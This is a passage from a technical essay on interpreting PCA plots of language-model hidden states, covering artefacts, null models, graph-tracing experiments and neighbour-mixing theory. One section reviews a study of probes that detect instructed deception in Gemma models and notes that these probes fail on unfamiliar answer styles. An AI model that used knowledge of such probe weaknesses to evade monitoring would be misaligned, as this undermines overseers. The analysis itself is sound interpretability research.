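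To see why, suppose that member A is on the left, C is on the right and B is halfway between, and that A and C differ on 100 votes. B agrees with A on 50 of them and with C on the other 50. If we code the votes as 0 and 1, the straight-line distance between two members is the square root of the number of votes on which they differ: 7.07 from A to B, 7.07 from B to C, and 10 from A to C. If the three points lay on a straight line, A and C would be 14.14 apart. Instead, the points form a right angle at B (own calculation). Each further step along the order changes different votes, so it goes in a new direction, as in the random walk.

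Diaconis and colleagues solve the case of many evenly spaced members, using a distance that levels off for members who are far apart. If $x$ runs from 0 on the left to 1 on the right, the first two components are close to

$$\sin\big(3.67(x-\tfrac12)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos\big(6.39(x-\tfrac12)\big)$$

The first component separates left from right, and the second separates the middle from both ends. Plotted together, they form the horseshoe. They account for about 52% and 18% of the total variance (own calculation). The second component is substantial, but it contains no information beyond the members' order, so interpreting it as a separate trait such as extremism would be a mistake.

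The order can be real, so Diaconis and colleagues compared it with an outside source, the ratings that Americans for Democratic Action gives members of Congress. The two mostly matched, except for two groups of relatively liberal Republicans whom the analysis placed far apart. For example, Mary Bono and Gil Gutknecht were both rated 15%, but they never took the liberal side on the same bill.

### Ordered items and unordered words

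These artefacts matter most for items that already have an order, such as dates, numbers, token positions, layers and training checkpoints. If hidden states for the years 1900 to 2000 form an arc, that is evidence that the model represents nearby years similarly, but the bend needs no further explanation. The days of the week also have an order, which is circular.

The words in Park and colleagues' graphs have no such order. They are placed on the grid at random, so the model's training could not have given them similarities that match the grid, such as "opera" being closer to "plane" than to "rock". Any smoothness over the graph must therefore come from the prompt. The simplest source is neighbour mixing. The geometry it produces is real, so it is not an artefact in the sense used here.

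Token positions can still create an artefact. A random walk tends to stay in one part of the grid for a while, so words that are neighbours on the grid often occur close together in the text. If hidden states also contain a component that is unrelated to the words but drifts slowly with position or differs between prompts, each word's class mean would include the average of that component over the places where the word occurred. Neighbours occur in similar places, so their class means would be similar. Averaging over 16 prompts reduces this effect, but only a simulation with the actual walks can show how much remains.

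### When the first component measures vector length

Hidden states differ in both length and direction, and differences in length can dominate a plot. The four made-up hidden states below come from two true and two false sentences.

| Sentence | Hidden state | Length | Hidden state at unit length |
|---|---|---|---|
| true, A | (10, 1) | 10.05 | (0.995, 0.100) |
| true, B | (20, 1) | 20.02 | (0.999, 0.050) |
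| false, C | (10, −1) | 10.05 | (0.995, −0.100) |
| false, D | (20, −1) | 20.02 | (0.999, −0.050) |

In the original hidden states, the first component is the first coordinate, which explains 96% of the variance and separates long vectors from short ones. After we divide each vector by its length, the first component is the second coordinate, which explains 99.9% of the variance and separates true from false.

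Lee (2026) reports a real example from Google's Gemma 3 4B in *When Language Describes the Impossible*. Lee gave the model 85 statements to classify, some coherent and others contradictory, paradoxical or hard to decide, and recorded the hidden state just before each classification. At layer 12, the first component explained 92.2% of the variance, but its correlation with vector length was 0.99995, so its large share is not good evidence that the model had reduced the task to a single dimension. After Lee scaled every vector to unit length, the share fell to 26.1%.

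If PCA finds a pattern after the vectors are scaled to unit length, that pattern cannot consist only of differences in length. It may still correlate with the original lengths, because long and short vectors may also point in different directions. Scaling can also discard information if the model uses length to represent something.

Differences in vector length would not produce the grid. The walk visits the four middle words about twice as often as the corners, and frequency might well affect the length of a class mean. That effect would separate the middle from the border and could distort the grid's spacing, but it would not put one side of the grid on the left and the other on the right.

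### Sixteen points in 4,096 dimensions

Sixteen centred class means have at most 15 principal components with nonzero variance, so the top two always explain at least 2/15 (13.3%) of the variance.

Random data come close to this minimum. If every class mean consists of 4,096 independent random numbers, the 15 variances all lie within about 12% of their average. The top two components then explain 13.3% to 15% of the variance, typically 14.6%. In real hidden states, however, the coordinates are strongly correlated and much of the variation lies in a few directions. The table gives the expected share of the top two components for several kinds of data that contain no graph (own calculations).

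| Sixteen points without graph structure | Share of the top two components |
|---|---|
| Equal variance in all 15 directions | 13.3% |
| Independent noise in 4,096 dimensions | about 14.6% |
| Independent noise confined to 50 dimensions | about 27% |
| Total variance broken into 15 pieces at random | 37.6% |
| Sixteen successive points of a random walk | 76.7% |

The fourth row is the "broken-stick" rule, which SOCR's data science course lists with parallel analysis and cross-validation as a standard way to choose the number of components. Explained variance means little without a baseline, because the values in the table vary so widely. A plot that captures 35% of the variance captures far more than it would for independent noise in 4,096 dimensions, but far less than it would for a random walk.

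Having so few points also makes it easier to find a pattern by searching, but a search can't plausibly account for a ring of ten words in exactly the right order. Ten words on a ring can have 9!/2 = 181,440 orders, ignoring starting point and direction. If the points happened to lie around a circle in random order, a single plot would show the correct order with a probability of 1 in 181,440. Park and colleagues could have chosen from 96 plots, which raises the chance to about 1 in 1,900 at most.

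The seven days of the week can be arranged around a circle in only 360 different orders, if rotations and reflections count as the same order. Among 96 independent plots of random points, the chance that at least one shows the correct order would be 23%. The real figure is lower, because neighbouring layers are similar and random points seldom form a clean circle. But searching over layers and components is clearly a more serious problem for small graphs than for large ones.

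### Structure that PCA misses

PCA ranks directions by variance, which need not match their importance to the model. A later layer can amplify a direction with little variance and not use one with a lot. In the table of true and false sentences, the direction that matters holds 4% of the variance. In a hidden state with thousands of dimensions, it could hold far less and never appear in a plot.

For example, the plots of Lee's statements show no separate clusters for the four kinds of statement, but a linear probe at layer 18 distinguished coherent statements from the rest with a balanced accuracy of 0.79 (guessing gives 0.50). A probe given only the number of tokens reached 0.54. At layer 12, where the first component was almost purely vector length, the linear probe still reached 0.69.

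Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, measured how much lower-ranked components improve a probe. Kumar instructed four Gemma 3 models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, to answer questions either honestly or falsely, and trained probes on the hidden states to distinguish the two conditions. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random deceptive example above a random honest one. It was between 0.61 and 0.80 with only the first component, and at least 0.977 in every model with ten. Two-dimensional plots of these hidden states would have made the difference look much weaker.

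A few unusual points can also displace the main pattern from the first component. *Mean-Shift PCA by Knockoff Mean* (Li, 2026) shows that a minority of points with a shifted average can make the first component almost perpendicular to the first component of the remaining points alone. The original components are still present, but further down the list. This is a legitimate reason to look beyond the first two components, as Park and colleagues did when the new ring for the days of the week appeared in components three and four. The statistical test then has to account for the larger search.

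Even when real factors dominate the variance, components may not match them one to one. Hope, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the construct validity of Principal Components Analysis*, generated data from known factors and counted how often a component matched exactly one factor. Averaged over many kinds of simulated data, this happened 57.9% of the time with two factors and 19.8% with ten. The rate was 45.4% when factors were uncorrelated and 29.6% when they were correlated, and it was also lower when all factors were equally important. When two factors are equally important, no direction in their shared plane stands out, so PCA may return any rotation of them. Rows and columns are equally important on a square grid, so we should look for a grid at any angle and not expect component one to be "row" and component two "column".

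### A null model that hides structure

A null model consists of data without the claimed structure, and the wrong one can make a significance test impossible to pass. Kumar subtracted the honest hidden state from the deceptive one for each example and ran PCA on the differences. Kumar then reversed the signs of randomly chosen differences and recalculated the components' variances, repeating this 1,000 times. A component counted as significant if its original variance exceeded the 95th percentile of the recalculated values.

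No component's variance exceeded the threshold in any of the four models. For the 4- and 27-billion-parameter models, Kumar also tested each of the three datasets separately and got the same result. The first component explained up to 90.2% of the variance, but its variance was only 0.798 to 1.000 times the threshold. Kumar concludes that deception does not form a coherent subspace and that the probes combine many features too weak to be significant on their own.

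The test does not support this conclusion, because reversing a vector's sign barely affects PCA. The variances depend on the product $dd^{\top}$ for each difference $d$, and $(-d)(-d)^{\top} = dd^{\top}$. Reversing signs changes only the average, which PCA subtracts at the start. If deception moves all hidden states in the same direction, the real differences have a large average, and centring removes it. After random reversals, the average is close to zero, so centring removes almost nothing and more variance is left.

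The four differences (5, 1), (5, −1), (3, 1) and (3, −1) all point in nearly the same direction. Their average is (4, 0), and after centring, the variance along the first coordinate is 1. Reversing the signs of the first and last differences changes the average to (0, 0) and the variance to 17 (own calculation). Even a very consistent shift therefore fails this test by a factor of 17. The test should produce ratios at or just below 1 for almost any data, so Kumar's result leaves open whether deception has a low-dimensional structure.

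Sign reversal is a sensible test of whether the average difference is zero. Parallel analysis tests the components instead, by shuffling each coordinate separately across the examples to destroy the correlations between coordinates. For hidden states it has the opposite weakness, because their coordinates are correlated for so many reasons that nearly any dataset will pass. Passing shows that some structure exists, but not that the structure is a grid.

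### Controls and what they rule out

For a claim about a particular graph, the most direct control is to shuffle the words' places on it. The class means and their components stay the same, since PCA never uses the graph. A full test has four steps:

1. Choose a measure of fit in advance, such as the normalised Dirichlet energy of the plotted points.
2. Calculate it for every layer and every pair of components under consideration, and keep the best value.
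3. Assign the words to the nodes at random and repeat step 2, including the search for the best value.
4. Repeat step 3 several thousand times and count how often a shuffled graph fits at least as well as the real one.

The researcher needs to repeat the search inside each shuffle to avoid comparing the best of 96 plots for the real graph with an arbitrary plot for each shuffled one. Lee uses a simpler correction for the same problem. No probe matched the real accuracy at layer 18 in 1,999 shuffles of the labels, which gives a p-value of 1/2,000. Lee multiplies this by the 35 depths tested to get 0.0175. The correction is stricter than necessary when neighbouring layers give similar results.

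Lee also shuffled labels only within each family of related statements, so that every shuffle kept one coherent statement per family. A grid needs a similar restriction, because corner words are rarer than middle words. Exchanging words only with others that have the same number of neighbours keeps differences in frequency the same in the real and the shuffled data. The 4×4 grid still has about 23 million such arrangements (4! × 8! × 4!, own calculation). A ring of four words has only three different orders, so a shuffle test can't give a p-value below one third.

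A label shuffle can rule out a chance match between the graph and an unrelated geometry, but not slow drift, because drift makes the class means follow the real graph and not the shuffled ones. Testing for drift requires simulated data that match the experiment in everything except the claimed structure. The simulation would keep the actual walks but replace each hidden state with the sum of a fixed vector for the word, a slowly drifting vector for the position and realistic noise, then apply the same averaging and PCA. If a grid appears, drift alone may explain the real one. If none appears, we can test neighbour mixing by adding part of the preceding word's vector to each simulated state.

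Brain researchers already use nulls of this kind. *Neurophysiological signatures of cortical micro-architecture* compares maps of brain activity with 10,000 permuted maps that have the same spatial smoothness. The study also reran PCA after excluding every feature correlated with signal quality, a possible confound. The first component of the remaining 3,819 features had a correlation of 0.93 with the original one, so signal quality was not the main reason for the pattern.

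Comparison with an untrained model matters for PCA as it does for probes. Even random attention heads add information from earlier tokens to the current hidden state. In a graph walk, the most recent tokens are words close to the current one on the graph, so the architecture and the prompt might produce a grid without training. If the untrained model shows no grid, training contributes to it, but the trained model may have learned only to copy the preceding word.

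Split-half replication means running PCA separately on two halves of the prompts and comparing the results. It rules out patterns that depend on the noise in one sample, but anything systematic will replicate, including vector length, word frequency and phantom waves. In simulations by Hope and colleagues, neither replication in a new sample nor a high share of explained variance reliably indicated that a component corresponded to a real factor.

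Held-out contexts are a harder test than held-out samples because they also change the conditions. Kumar's probe for the largest model had an AUROC of 0.993 on ordinary answers but averaged 0.485, no better than guessing, when the model had to answer in styles such as a pirate's or a poet's. When trained on four of these styles, the probe reached 0.983 on four others. The original probe had evidently relied on features of one style of answer.

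For graph tracing, the researcher would find the principal directions with one set of prompts and project the hidden states from another set onto them. If the new prompts are different walks over the same grid and the grid still appears clearly, the directions do not fit only the original walks. A harder test moves the same words to different places on the grid. If the directions belong to particular words, the projection should now look jumbled. If the new grid appears in the old directions, the model represents places on a grid independently of the words that occupy them.

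## Why does the graph appear in the leading components?

The prompt makes the hidden states of neighbouring words similar. The graph is recognisable in a plot of the first two components only if this pattern also accounts for more variance than the other differences between the words, because PCA orders components by variance.

Researchers have proposed three explanations. The model may run an optimisation that makes neighbours similar, its attention heads may simply mix each word with the one before it, or repeated averaging over many layers may remove everything except the smoothest patterns. All three rely on the graph Laplacian, a matrix that measures how smooth a pattern is on a graph.

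### The Laplacian and spectral embedding

The Laplacian is $L = D - A$. The adjacency matrix $A$ has a 1 for every pair of neighbours and a 0 everywhere else, and $D$ has each word's number of neighbours on its diagonal. If $x$ assigns one number to each word, then

$$x^{\top} L\, x = \sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{edges}} (x_i - x_j)^2$$

This is the Dirichlet energy of the pattern $x$. The eigenvectors of $L$ are patterns that the matrix only rescales, and if a pattern has length one, its eigenvalue is its energy. A row of four words has four such patterns (own calculation):

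| apple | bird | car | egg | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.65 | 0.27 | −0.27 | −0.65 | 0.59 |
| 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.27 | −0.65 | 0.65 | −0.27 | 3.41 |

The constant pattern has zero energy, but it puts every word at the same point in a drawing. A spectral embedding therefore uses the two smoothest non-constant patterns as the horizontal and vertical coordinates. On a ring, these are a sine and a cosine that each complete one cycle, so the drawing is a circle. On a square grid, one pattern changes from column to column and the other from row to row, so the drawing is a grid.

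### The energy minimisation hypothesis

Park and colleagues noticed that spectral embeddings look very similar to their plots of hidden states. They suggest that the model internally minimises the Dirichlet energy as it reads, and relate this to earlier claims that in-context learning is a form of implicit optimisation. They prove a theorem about the table $H$ of class means to connect the idea to PCA.

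Minimising the energy without any constraint would make all class means identical. The theorem therefore requires a minimum amount of spread, stated in terms of the singular values $\sigma_k$ of $H$ before centring:

$$\min_H E(H) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sigma_k(H) \ge \varepsilon_k, \qquad \varepsilon_1 > \varepsilon_2 > \dots > \varepsilon_s > 0$$

If $H$ solves this problem, its principal components are the non-constant eigenvectors of the Laplacian, from the smoothest upwards. The proof has four steps:

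1. The singular value decomposition splits $H$ into perpendicular patterns $u_k$ over the words, and the energy splits with it: $E(H) = \sum_k \sigma_k^2\, E(u_k)$.
2. Energies are never negative, so the minimum has singular values no larger than the constraints require.
3. A theorem of Ky Fan from 1949 implies that the total is lowest when the smoothest pattern has the largest singular value, the next smoothest has the second largest, and so on.
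4. The smoothest pattern is the constant one. PCA removes it by centring, so the first component is the second eigenvector.

The row of four words illustrates the third step. Suppose the constraints require squared singular values of 3 and 1 for two non-constant patterns. Assigning 3 to the pattern with energy 0.59 and 1 to the pattern with energy 2 gives a total energy of 3.76, while the opposite assignment gives 6.59 (own calculation).

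Park and colleagues then measured how closely the components of real hidden states match the predicted patterns. A cosine of 1 is a perfect match. The last column shows the average for a random pattern over the same number of words (own calculation).

| Graph | First component | Second component | Random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 16 words | 0.950 | 0.954 | 0.21 |
| Ring, 10 words | 0.942 | 0.930 | 0.27 |
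| Honeycomb, 30 words | 0.745 | 0.755 | 0.15 |

The match is much too close to be a coincidence, although it is looser for the honeycomb than for the grid. The predicted pattern accounts for about 90% of each component on the grid and 56% on the honeycomb, as measured by the squared cosine.

On the grid and the ring, the two smoothest patterns have equal energy, so any rotation of them is an equally valid pair. Park and colleagues don't say which rotation they used, and a bad choice would lower the cosines even if the match were perfect. Comparing the planes that the two pairs span would avoid this.

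### Why the match does not show an optimisation

The theorem describes the components when the energy is at its constrained minimum, but it does not show that hidden states with such components came from minimising anything. If the singular vectors of the class means are the Laplacian's eigenvectors in order of smoothness, then setting each $\varepsilon_k$ to the corresponding singular value makes the class means a solution to the minimisation problem, whatever process produced them. The cosines are therefore evidence that smooth patterns dominate, but a process with no objective could also make them dominate.

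The formal version of the hypothesis states only that the energy falls as the context gets longer. This describes an outcome, and it does not always occur. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* reports replications with Google's Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13B. Hidden states generally came to match the graph, but for some combinations of model and graph the match formed early and then got worse. On their 16-word ring, Kowalyshyn and colleagues measured a normalised energy of 0.785 at short context and 0.828 ± 0.076 at 1,400 tokens, so the energy did not measurably fall, although the ring became clearer in the plot.

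If the edges seen so far leave the graph in several separate pieces, a pattern can take a different constant value on each piece and still have zero energy. The leading components would then show only which piece each word belongs to. Park and colleagues derive this result and use it to support their comparison with percolation. It could apply to the ring prompts, which consist of random pairs, but it fits the grid less well because the words visited by a single walk always form one connected piece.

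### Neighbour mixing

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* proposes a process that needs no optimisation. In a random walk on the graph, the previous word is always a neighbour of the current one, so previous-token heads always copy from a neighbour. Over a long walk, each of a word's neighbours comes before it equally often. The class mean for "opera" should therefore contain the vector for "opera" plus an average of the vectors for its neighbours, "egg", "plane" and "mango".

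The post tests this with a toy model. It assigns each of the 16 words on the grid a vector of 4,096 independent random numbers, in which PCA shows no trace of a grid. It then applies one round of mixing:

$$\tilde e_i = e_i + \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j\,\in\,N(i)} e_j$$

Here $N(i)$ is the set of word $i$'s neighbours. After this one step, the first two components show a clear grid. The toy model has no layers, training or predictions, so a grid can appear in a PCA plot without them.

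A ring of 16 words shows why this works, because every step can be calculated exactly (own calculation). Take a wave that completes $k$ cycles around the ring, with the value $\cos(\theta j)$ at word $j$ and $\theta = 360°k/16$. The average of a word's two neighbours is

$$\frac{\cos\theta(j-1) + \cos\theta(j+1)}{2} = \cos\theta\,\cos\theta j$$

Adding this average to the original wave multiplies the wave by $1 + \cos\theta$ and its variance by $(1+\cos\theta)^2$. Random vectors have roughly equal variance in all 15 non-constant patterns before mixing. Afterwards, the slow waves have most of it:

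| Cycles around the ring | Variance multiplied by | Share before mixing | Share after mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.70 | 13.3% | 37.0% |
| 2 | 2.91 | 13.3% | 29.1% |
| 3 | 1.91 | 13.3% | 19.1% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 13.3% | 10.0% |
| 5 | 0.38 | 13.3% | 3.8% |
| 6 | 0.09 | 13.3% | 0.9% |
| 7 | 0.01 | 13.3% | 0.1% |
| 8 | 0 | 6.7% | 0% |

Each row up to 7 covers two components, a sine and a cosine. The pair with one cycle rises from about 13% to 37% of the variance, and plotting one against the other gives the ring. These two components are also the smoothest eigenvectors of the Laplacian, since on a ring the mixing step multiplies by $2 - L/2$. So one round of averaging produces the components that Park and colleagues' theorem predicts, in the same order.

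The normalised energy of a wave on the ring is $1-\cos\theta$. Averaging this over the waves, weighted by their variance, gives the energy after mixing:

$$E_{\text{norm}} = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{15}(1+\cos\theta_k)^2(1-\cos\theta_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{15}(1+\cos\theta_k)^2} = \frac{8}{20} = 0.40$$

Before mixing, the energy was 1.07. Kowalyshyn and colleagues treat a low energy as a sign that the model has internalised the graph beyond what word co-occurrence alone would produce. But copying the preceding word once at full strength gives 0.40, far below the 0.785 and 0.828 they measured. If the neighbours' average has a weight of 0.26 instead of 1, the toy model gives an energy of 0.83, and the top two components still explain 21% of the variance (own calculation). The energies they measured are therefore well within the range that simple mixing can produce.

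Other papers' energy values are on different scales. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* divides by the squared distances between all pairs of words, which would give the mixed ring an energy of 0.05 and the unmixed one 0.13 (own calculation).

Mixing also produces a ring when the prompt is made of random pairs of neighbours. Only the second word of each pair follows a neighbour. The first follows a random word, and over many occurrences these random words add nearly the same average vector to every class mean, which PCA removes by centring. The ring should be weaker than for a walk but still visible.

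### Removing attention heads

The toy model shows only that mixing can produce a grid. To test whether it does so in Llama-3.1-8B, *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* removes attention heads by setting their output to zero. It ranks all 1,024 heads by how strongly they show the previous-token pattern and the induction pattern on a repeated sequence of 32 random tokens. The accuracies below are averages over 16 walks.

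| Heads removed | Rule-following accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 |
| Top 4 induction heads | about 0.60 |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 |
| 32 random other heads | about 0.85 |

Guessing evenly among the 16 words would score about 0.20. Without the top induction heads, accuracy still rises as the context grows, but without the top previous-token heads it levels off. One would expect this of an induction circuit, because other induction heads can partly replace the missing ones, but all of them depend on information about which word came before each earlier position.

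Removing the top 32 induction heads cuts accuracy by more than half but leaves the grid visible in the PCA plot, so the grid is not sufficient for good predictions. Removing the top 32 previous-token heads, which copy the preceding word, disrupts the grid, so the grid depends on them.

This is the best evidence so far for neighbour mixing in the real model, but the controls could be better. The random heads were not matched to the previous-token heads by layer or output size, and setting a head's output to zero can disturb later layers in ways unrelated to the information it copies. The grids were also compared by looking at plots. A normalised energy for each condition, including the one with random heads removed, would show how much of the structure is lost.

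The results also don't show whether the model uses the grid. Induction heads might read a word's position from the grid, in which case removing them would leave the grid intact and still reduce accuracy. A more direct test is to remove the grid's subspace, as jackransome did in experiments covered under "Does the model use the geometry to make its predictions?".

Individual hidden states also show signs of mixing. The post projects the last 200 hidden states of a 1,400-token walk onto the plane of the class means. States for the same word cluster by the preceding word, and each cluster tends to lie between the two words' means. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) finds the same kind of information in a much smaller, two-layer transformer. The hidden state at each position carries information about a pair of neighbouring states, which an induction head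 in the second layer then uses.

### What one round of mixing leaves out

A real attention head does not add the preceding word's vector unchanged. It first multiplies it by $W_O W_V$, which can pass on at most 128 of the 4,096 dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B. The post acknowledges this simplification, and the ring shows how much it matters (own calculation). Suppose that a head writes a transformed copy of each word's vector, with the same length as the original and a cosine of $\rho$ with it. Mixing then multiplies the variance of each wave by

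$$1 + 2\rho\cos\theta + \cos^2\theta$$

If $\rho$ is 1, this is the earlier formula. If $\rho$ is 0, so that the copies are perpendicular to the originals, the largest multiplier, 2, belongs to the pattern that alternates from each word to the next. The waves with one and seven cycles come next, tied at 1.85. A plot of the first two components would therefore not show a ring, even though the hidden states would still contain full information about each word's neighbours.

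Once the overlap $\rho$ exceeds 0.04, the wave with one cycle again has the largest multiplier. The toy model therefore doesn't depend on exact copying, but the copied information must share some directions with the word's own vector.

The late appearance of the grid is a more serious problem, as the post also acknowledges. Previous-token heads are active from the start of the walk, so if mixing were the whole explanation, the grid should appear early. Park and colleagues average over the last 50 tokens of each prompt, whether the context has 200 tokens or 1,400, so each class mean includes about the same number of occurrences at both lengths. The grid is still much clearer at 1,400 tokens, so the delay can't be explained by class means needing more occurrences before the neighbours balance out. The individual hidden states must change as the context grows, and a fixed amount of mixing does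 not explain why.

The toy model also mixes only once, whereas Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and the evidence covers only the 4×4 grid. Llama might build a geometry in some other way in tasks that it cannot solve by recalling pairs of adjacent words.

### Convergence over context and layers

Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025), in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*, extend the analysis to many layers and a growing context. Yang and Tanaka had also worked on the original graph tracing paper. Their theory describes a simplified transformer in which the attention weights are given in advance instead of being calculated from the hidden states. At each layer, attention is a weighted combination of four types:

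- attention to earlier occurrences of the current word, including the current position, with weight $\rho_A$;
- attention to occurrences of its neighbours on the graph, with weight $\rho_B$;
- attention to all words, with weight $\rho_O$;
- attention to the first token of the prompt, with weight $\rho_T$.

Within each of the first three types, attention must divide its weight among the eligible words roughly in proportion to their frequency, without concentrating on early tokens.

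The first theorem concerns context length. Yang and colleagues suppose that the hidden states entering a layer settle towards one fixed vector per word, with a deviation of at most $\gamma/\sqrt{k}$ at position $k$. They prove that the states after attention then settle in the same way, up to a logarithmic factor, so attention effectively operates on the fixed vectors. If $z_x$ is the fixed vector for word $x$ and $\pi_y$ is the long-run frequency of word $y$, the vector after attention is

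$$z'_x = \rho_A z_x + \rho_B\,\frac{\sum_{y\in N(x)} \pi_y z_y}{\sum_{y\in N(x)} \pi_y} + (\text{terms that are the same for every word})$$

PCA removes the shared terms by centring. The remaining terms again mix neighbours, but with more weight on frequent ones. The residual stream adds the word's old vector at every layer, which only raises $\rho_A$ by 1.

In the second theorem, each layer shrinks rough patterns relative to smooth ones by at least a fixed factor, so only the smooth patterns remain in the limit of infinite context and infinitely many layers. Yang and colleagues call this a low-frequency bias and use it to explain why the words' ordinary meanings fade from the plots, since similarities in meaning that don't follow the graph are mostly rough patterns on it.

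The ring shows the effect of repeating the mixing step at full strength (own calculation):

| Rounds of mixing | Share of the top two components | Normalised energy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 1.07 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.40 |
| 2 | 51% | 0.26 |
| 5 | 75% | 0.14 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0.076 |

Kowalyshyn and colleagues measured energies of about 0.8 at layer 26, far from this limit. The theory may describe which way hidden states move, but in a real model much of the difference between words remains.

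### How well the assumptions hold

The theory allows other operations between the attention layers, such as the small networks that process each position separately, as long as they do not amplify rough patterns enough to undo the smoothing. Yang and colleagues prove that some simple functions meet the theory's basic conditions, but in Llama-3.1-8B they check only the attention. They find that more than 72% of the attention weight goes to the current word, its neighbours or the first token.

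That percentage is hard to interpret because it combines the attention that contributes to the geometry with the large share that language models often put on the first token. On the 4×4 grid, a head that spread its attention evenly over all positions would also put 28% of it on the current word and its neighbours (own calculation). A separate figure for neighbours, compared with this baseline, would be more informative.

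Measuring the energy in different patterns supports the theory more directly. After scaling the hidden states to the same overall size at every layer, Yang and colleagues find that the total energy falls with depth while the energy in the smoothest patterns rises. The total falls without reaching zero because the variance moves from rough patterns to smooth ones, which still have some energy.

They also tested a prediction about noise by replacing 1% of the steps in a walk with jumps to a random word and counting invalid steps over the last 500 tokens. The number stayed roughly constant in the input but fell to zero in the model's predictions once the context was long enough.

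Induction heads could produce the same result without a low-frequency bias. After 1,400 tokens on the 16-word grid, each word has on average appeared about 87 times and been followed by an invalid word less than once (own calculation). A model that predicts whatever has most often followed the current word would ignore these rare errors.

### The compressed edges of the grid

Like Park and colleagues, Yang and colleagues attribute the tighter spacing near the grid's border to word frequency, but they propose a different mechanism. They argue that attention favours frequent neighbours, so the model in effect works with a reweighted graph, where each connection's weight is proportional to the product of the two words' frequencies. They plot two eigenvectors of this graph's normalised adjacency matrix and find that they closely match the measured components.

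Comparing the spacing under different rules suggests that the reweighting is not needed (own calculation). The table shows the gap between the two middle columns of the 4×4 grid divided by the gap between an outer column and its neighbor.

| Rule | Middle gap divided by outer gap |
|---|---|
| Evenly spaced grid | 1.00 |
| Spectral embedding of the ordinary Laplacian | 1.41 |
| Repeated averaging, all neighbours equal | 1.63 |
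| Repeated averaging, frequent neighbours count more | 1.28 in border rows, 1.36 in inner rows |

All three smoothing rules compress the edges, and weighting by frequency compresses them least. The plotted eigenvectors look more compressed because of scaling. By the theorem, a word's coordinates are the eigenvector's values divided by the square root of the word's total connection strength on the reweighted graph. Without this division, frequent words in the middle move outwards, and the ratio rises to about 2.8.

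Any pattern that is smooth on a bounded grid has to flatten out near the border, where words have no neighbours on one side, so the compressed edges are weak evidence for any one explanation.

### How far the theory reconciles the other two accounts

Yang and colleagues reject energy minimisation as the underlying cause. They point out that it would not explain why a model should minimise energy, and that the model doesn't reach zero-energy solutions even though they are easy to find. They attribute the falling energy to repeated averaging. Their account keeps Park and colleagues' description of the components as a spectral embedding but does not require an internal optimisation.

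The theory uses the same arithmetic as neighbour mixing but differs on which attention heads perform it. A previous-token head puts nearly all its weight on one neighbour, the preceding word, whereas the theory requires attention to spread over past occurrences of all the neighbours. If the theory held exactly, the hidden states for "opera" would become nearly identical whether the preceding word was "egg" or "plane". Instead, the plot of individual hidden states shows separate clusters for different preceding words even after more than 1,200 tokens. Class means don't reveal this difference, because averaging over many occurrences gives nearly the same result under either attention pattern.

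The theory partly explains why the grid appears late. Its bound on how far hidden states deviate from their final positions shrinks roughly with the inverse square root of the context length, by a factor of 2.6 between 200 and 1,400 tokens. But the theory assumes that attention goes to the current word's neighbours from the start of the walk, when the context does not yet contain the information needed to identify them.

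Induction heads could supply the missing step, because they attend only to the current word's neighbours in the graph. They also find more matches as the walk goes on, so the mixing would grow with context. However, the grid remained after the top 32 induction heads were removed. Weaker induction heads may have been enough, since accuracy kept rising without the strongest ones, but nobody has shown that they maintain the grid.

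Predicting the next word may also cause mixing. Shi and Cao (2025), in *Towards Understanding Transformers in Learning Random Walks*, prove that a one-layer transformer trained on walks around a single ring learns to attend to the last position and multiply it by the table of one-step probabilities. When both directions are equally likely, the output is an average of the two neighbours. Their model learns the ring in training rather than from the prompt, so the result is only an analogy. But any model that predicts neighbours well must represent them in its last layers, and Park and colleagues' clearest plots come from deep layers.

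Inserting the same filler word between consecutive steps of the walk could separate these possibilities. Previous-token heads would then copy the same filler into every word's hidden state, and PCA would remove it when centring the data. If the grid still appeared, some other part of the model would have to be bringing the neighbours together.

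## What does it mean when two structures lie in orthogonal subspaces?

Two subspaces of activation space are orthogonal if every direction in one is perpendicular to every direction in the other. If a model kept a grid in one plane and a ring in an orthogonal plane, a later layer could read a word's place on the grid without interference from its place on the ring. This would help a model that tracks two structures at once, and Kowalyshyn and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B represents a grid and a ring this way. They find this hard to reconcile with a model that only copies local transitions.

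### A prompt built from two graphs

Kowalyshyn and colleagues use prompts that interleave walks over a 4×4 grid with walks over a 16-word ring, in segments of 100 tokens. A mixture ratio, $\rho$, sets the probability that a segment comes from the ring. The two graphs use different words in one version of the experiment, but share the same 16 words in the version discussed here, so every word has one set of neighbours on the grid and another on the ring. After 1,400 tokens, they calculate the class means at layer 26 and run PCA on them.

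When $\rho$ is 0.5, they find that the hidden states encode both graphs at once "in orthogonal subspaces". They argue that an induction circuit would accumulate the transitions of both walks into a single blended representation. Two separable global structures would suggest that the model has inferred that there are two graphs. However, they conclude that structure inference operates in parallel with copying by induction circuits, partly because of the patching and steering experiments covered under "Does the model use the geometry to make its predictions?".

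They also offer behavioural evidence. They fit S-shaped curves to accuracy as the context grows, and each curve includes an initial bias against its graph. The bias may depend on the number of bits needed to list the graph's edges, which is 96 for the grid and 64 for the ring. The fitted bias is stronger against the grid, and accuracy on the grid rises later as the ring's share of the prompt increases. In their view, heads that copy transitions regardless of the graph would show neither effect.

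But any learner would show the second effect, because a larger share for the ring leaves fewer grid transitions in a prompt of the same length. The first effect depends on comparing just two graphs, which differ in more than the length of their edge lists. A word has two neighbours on the ring and up to four on the grid, so a copier has less evidence for each transition on the grid. In the shared-word version, one fitted parameter also reached the limit of its permitted range, which Kowalyshyn and colleagues acknowledge may have made the complexity penalty look too small.

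### One projection with two sets of lines

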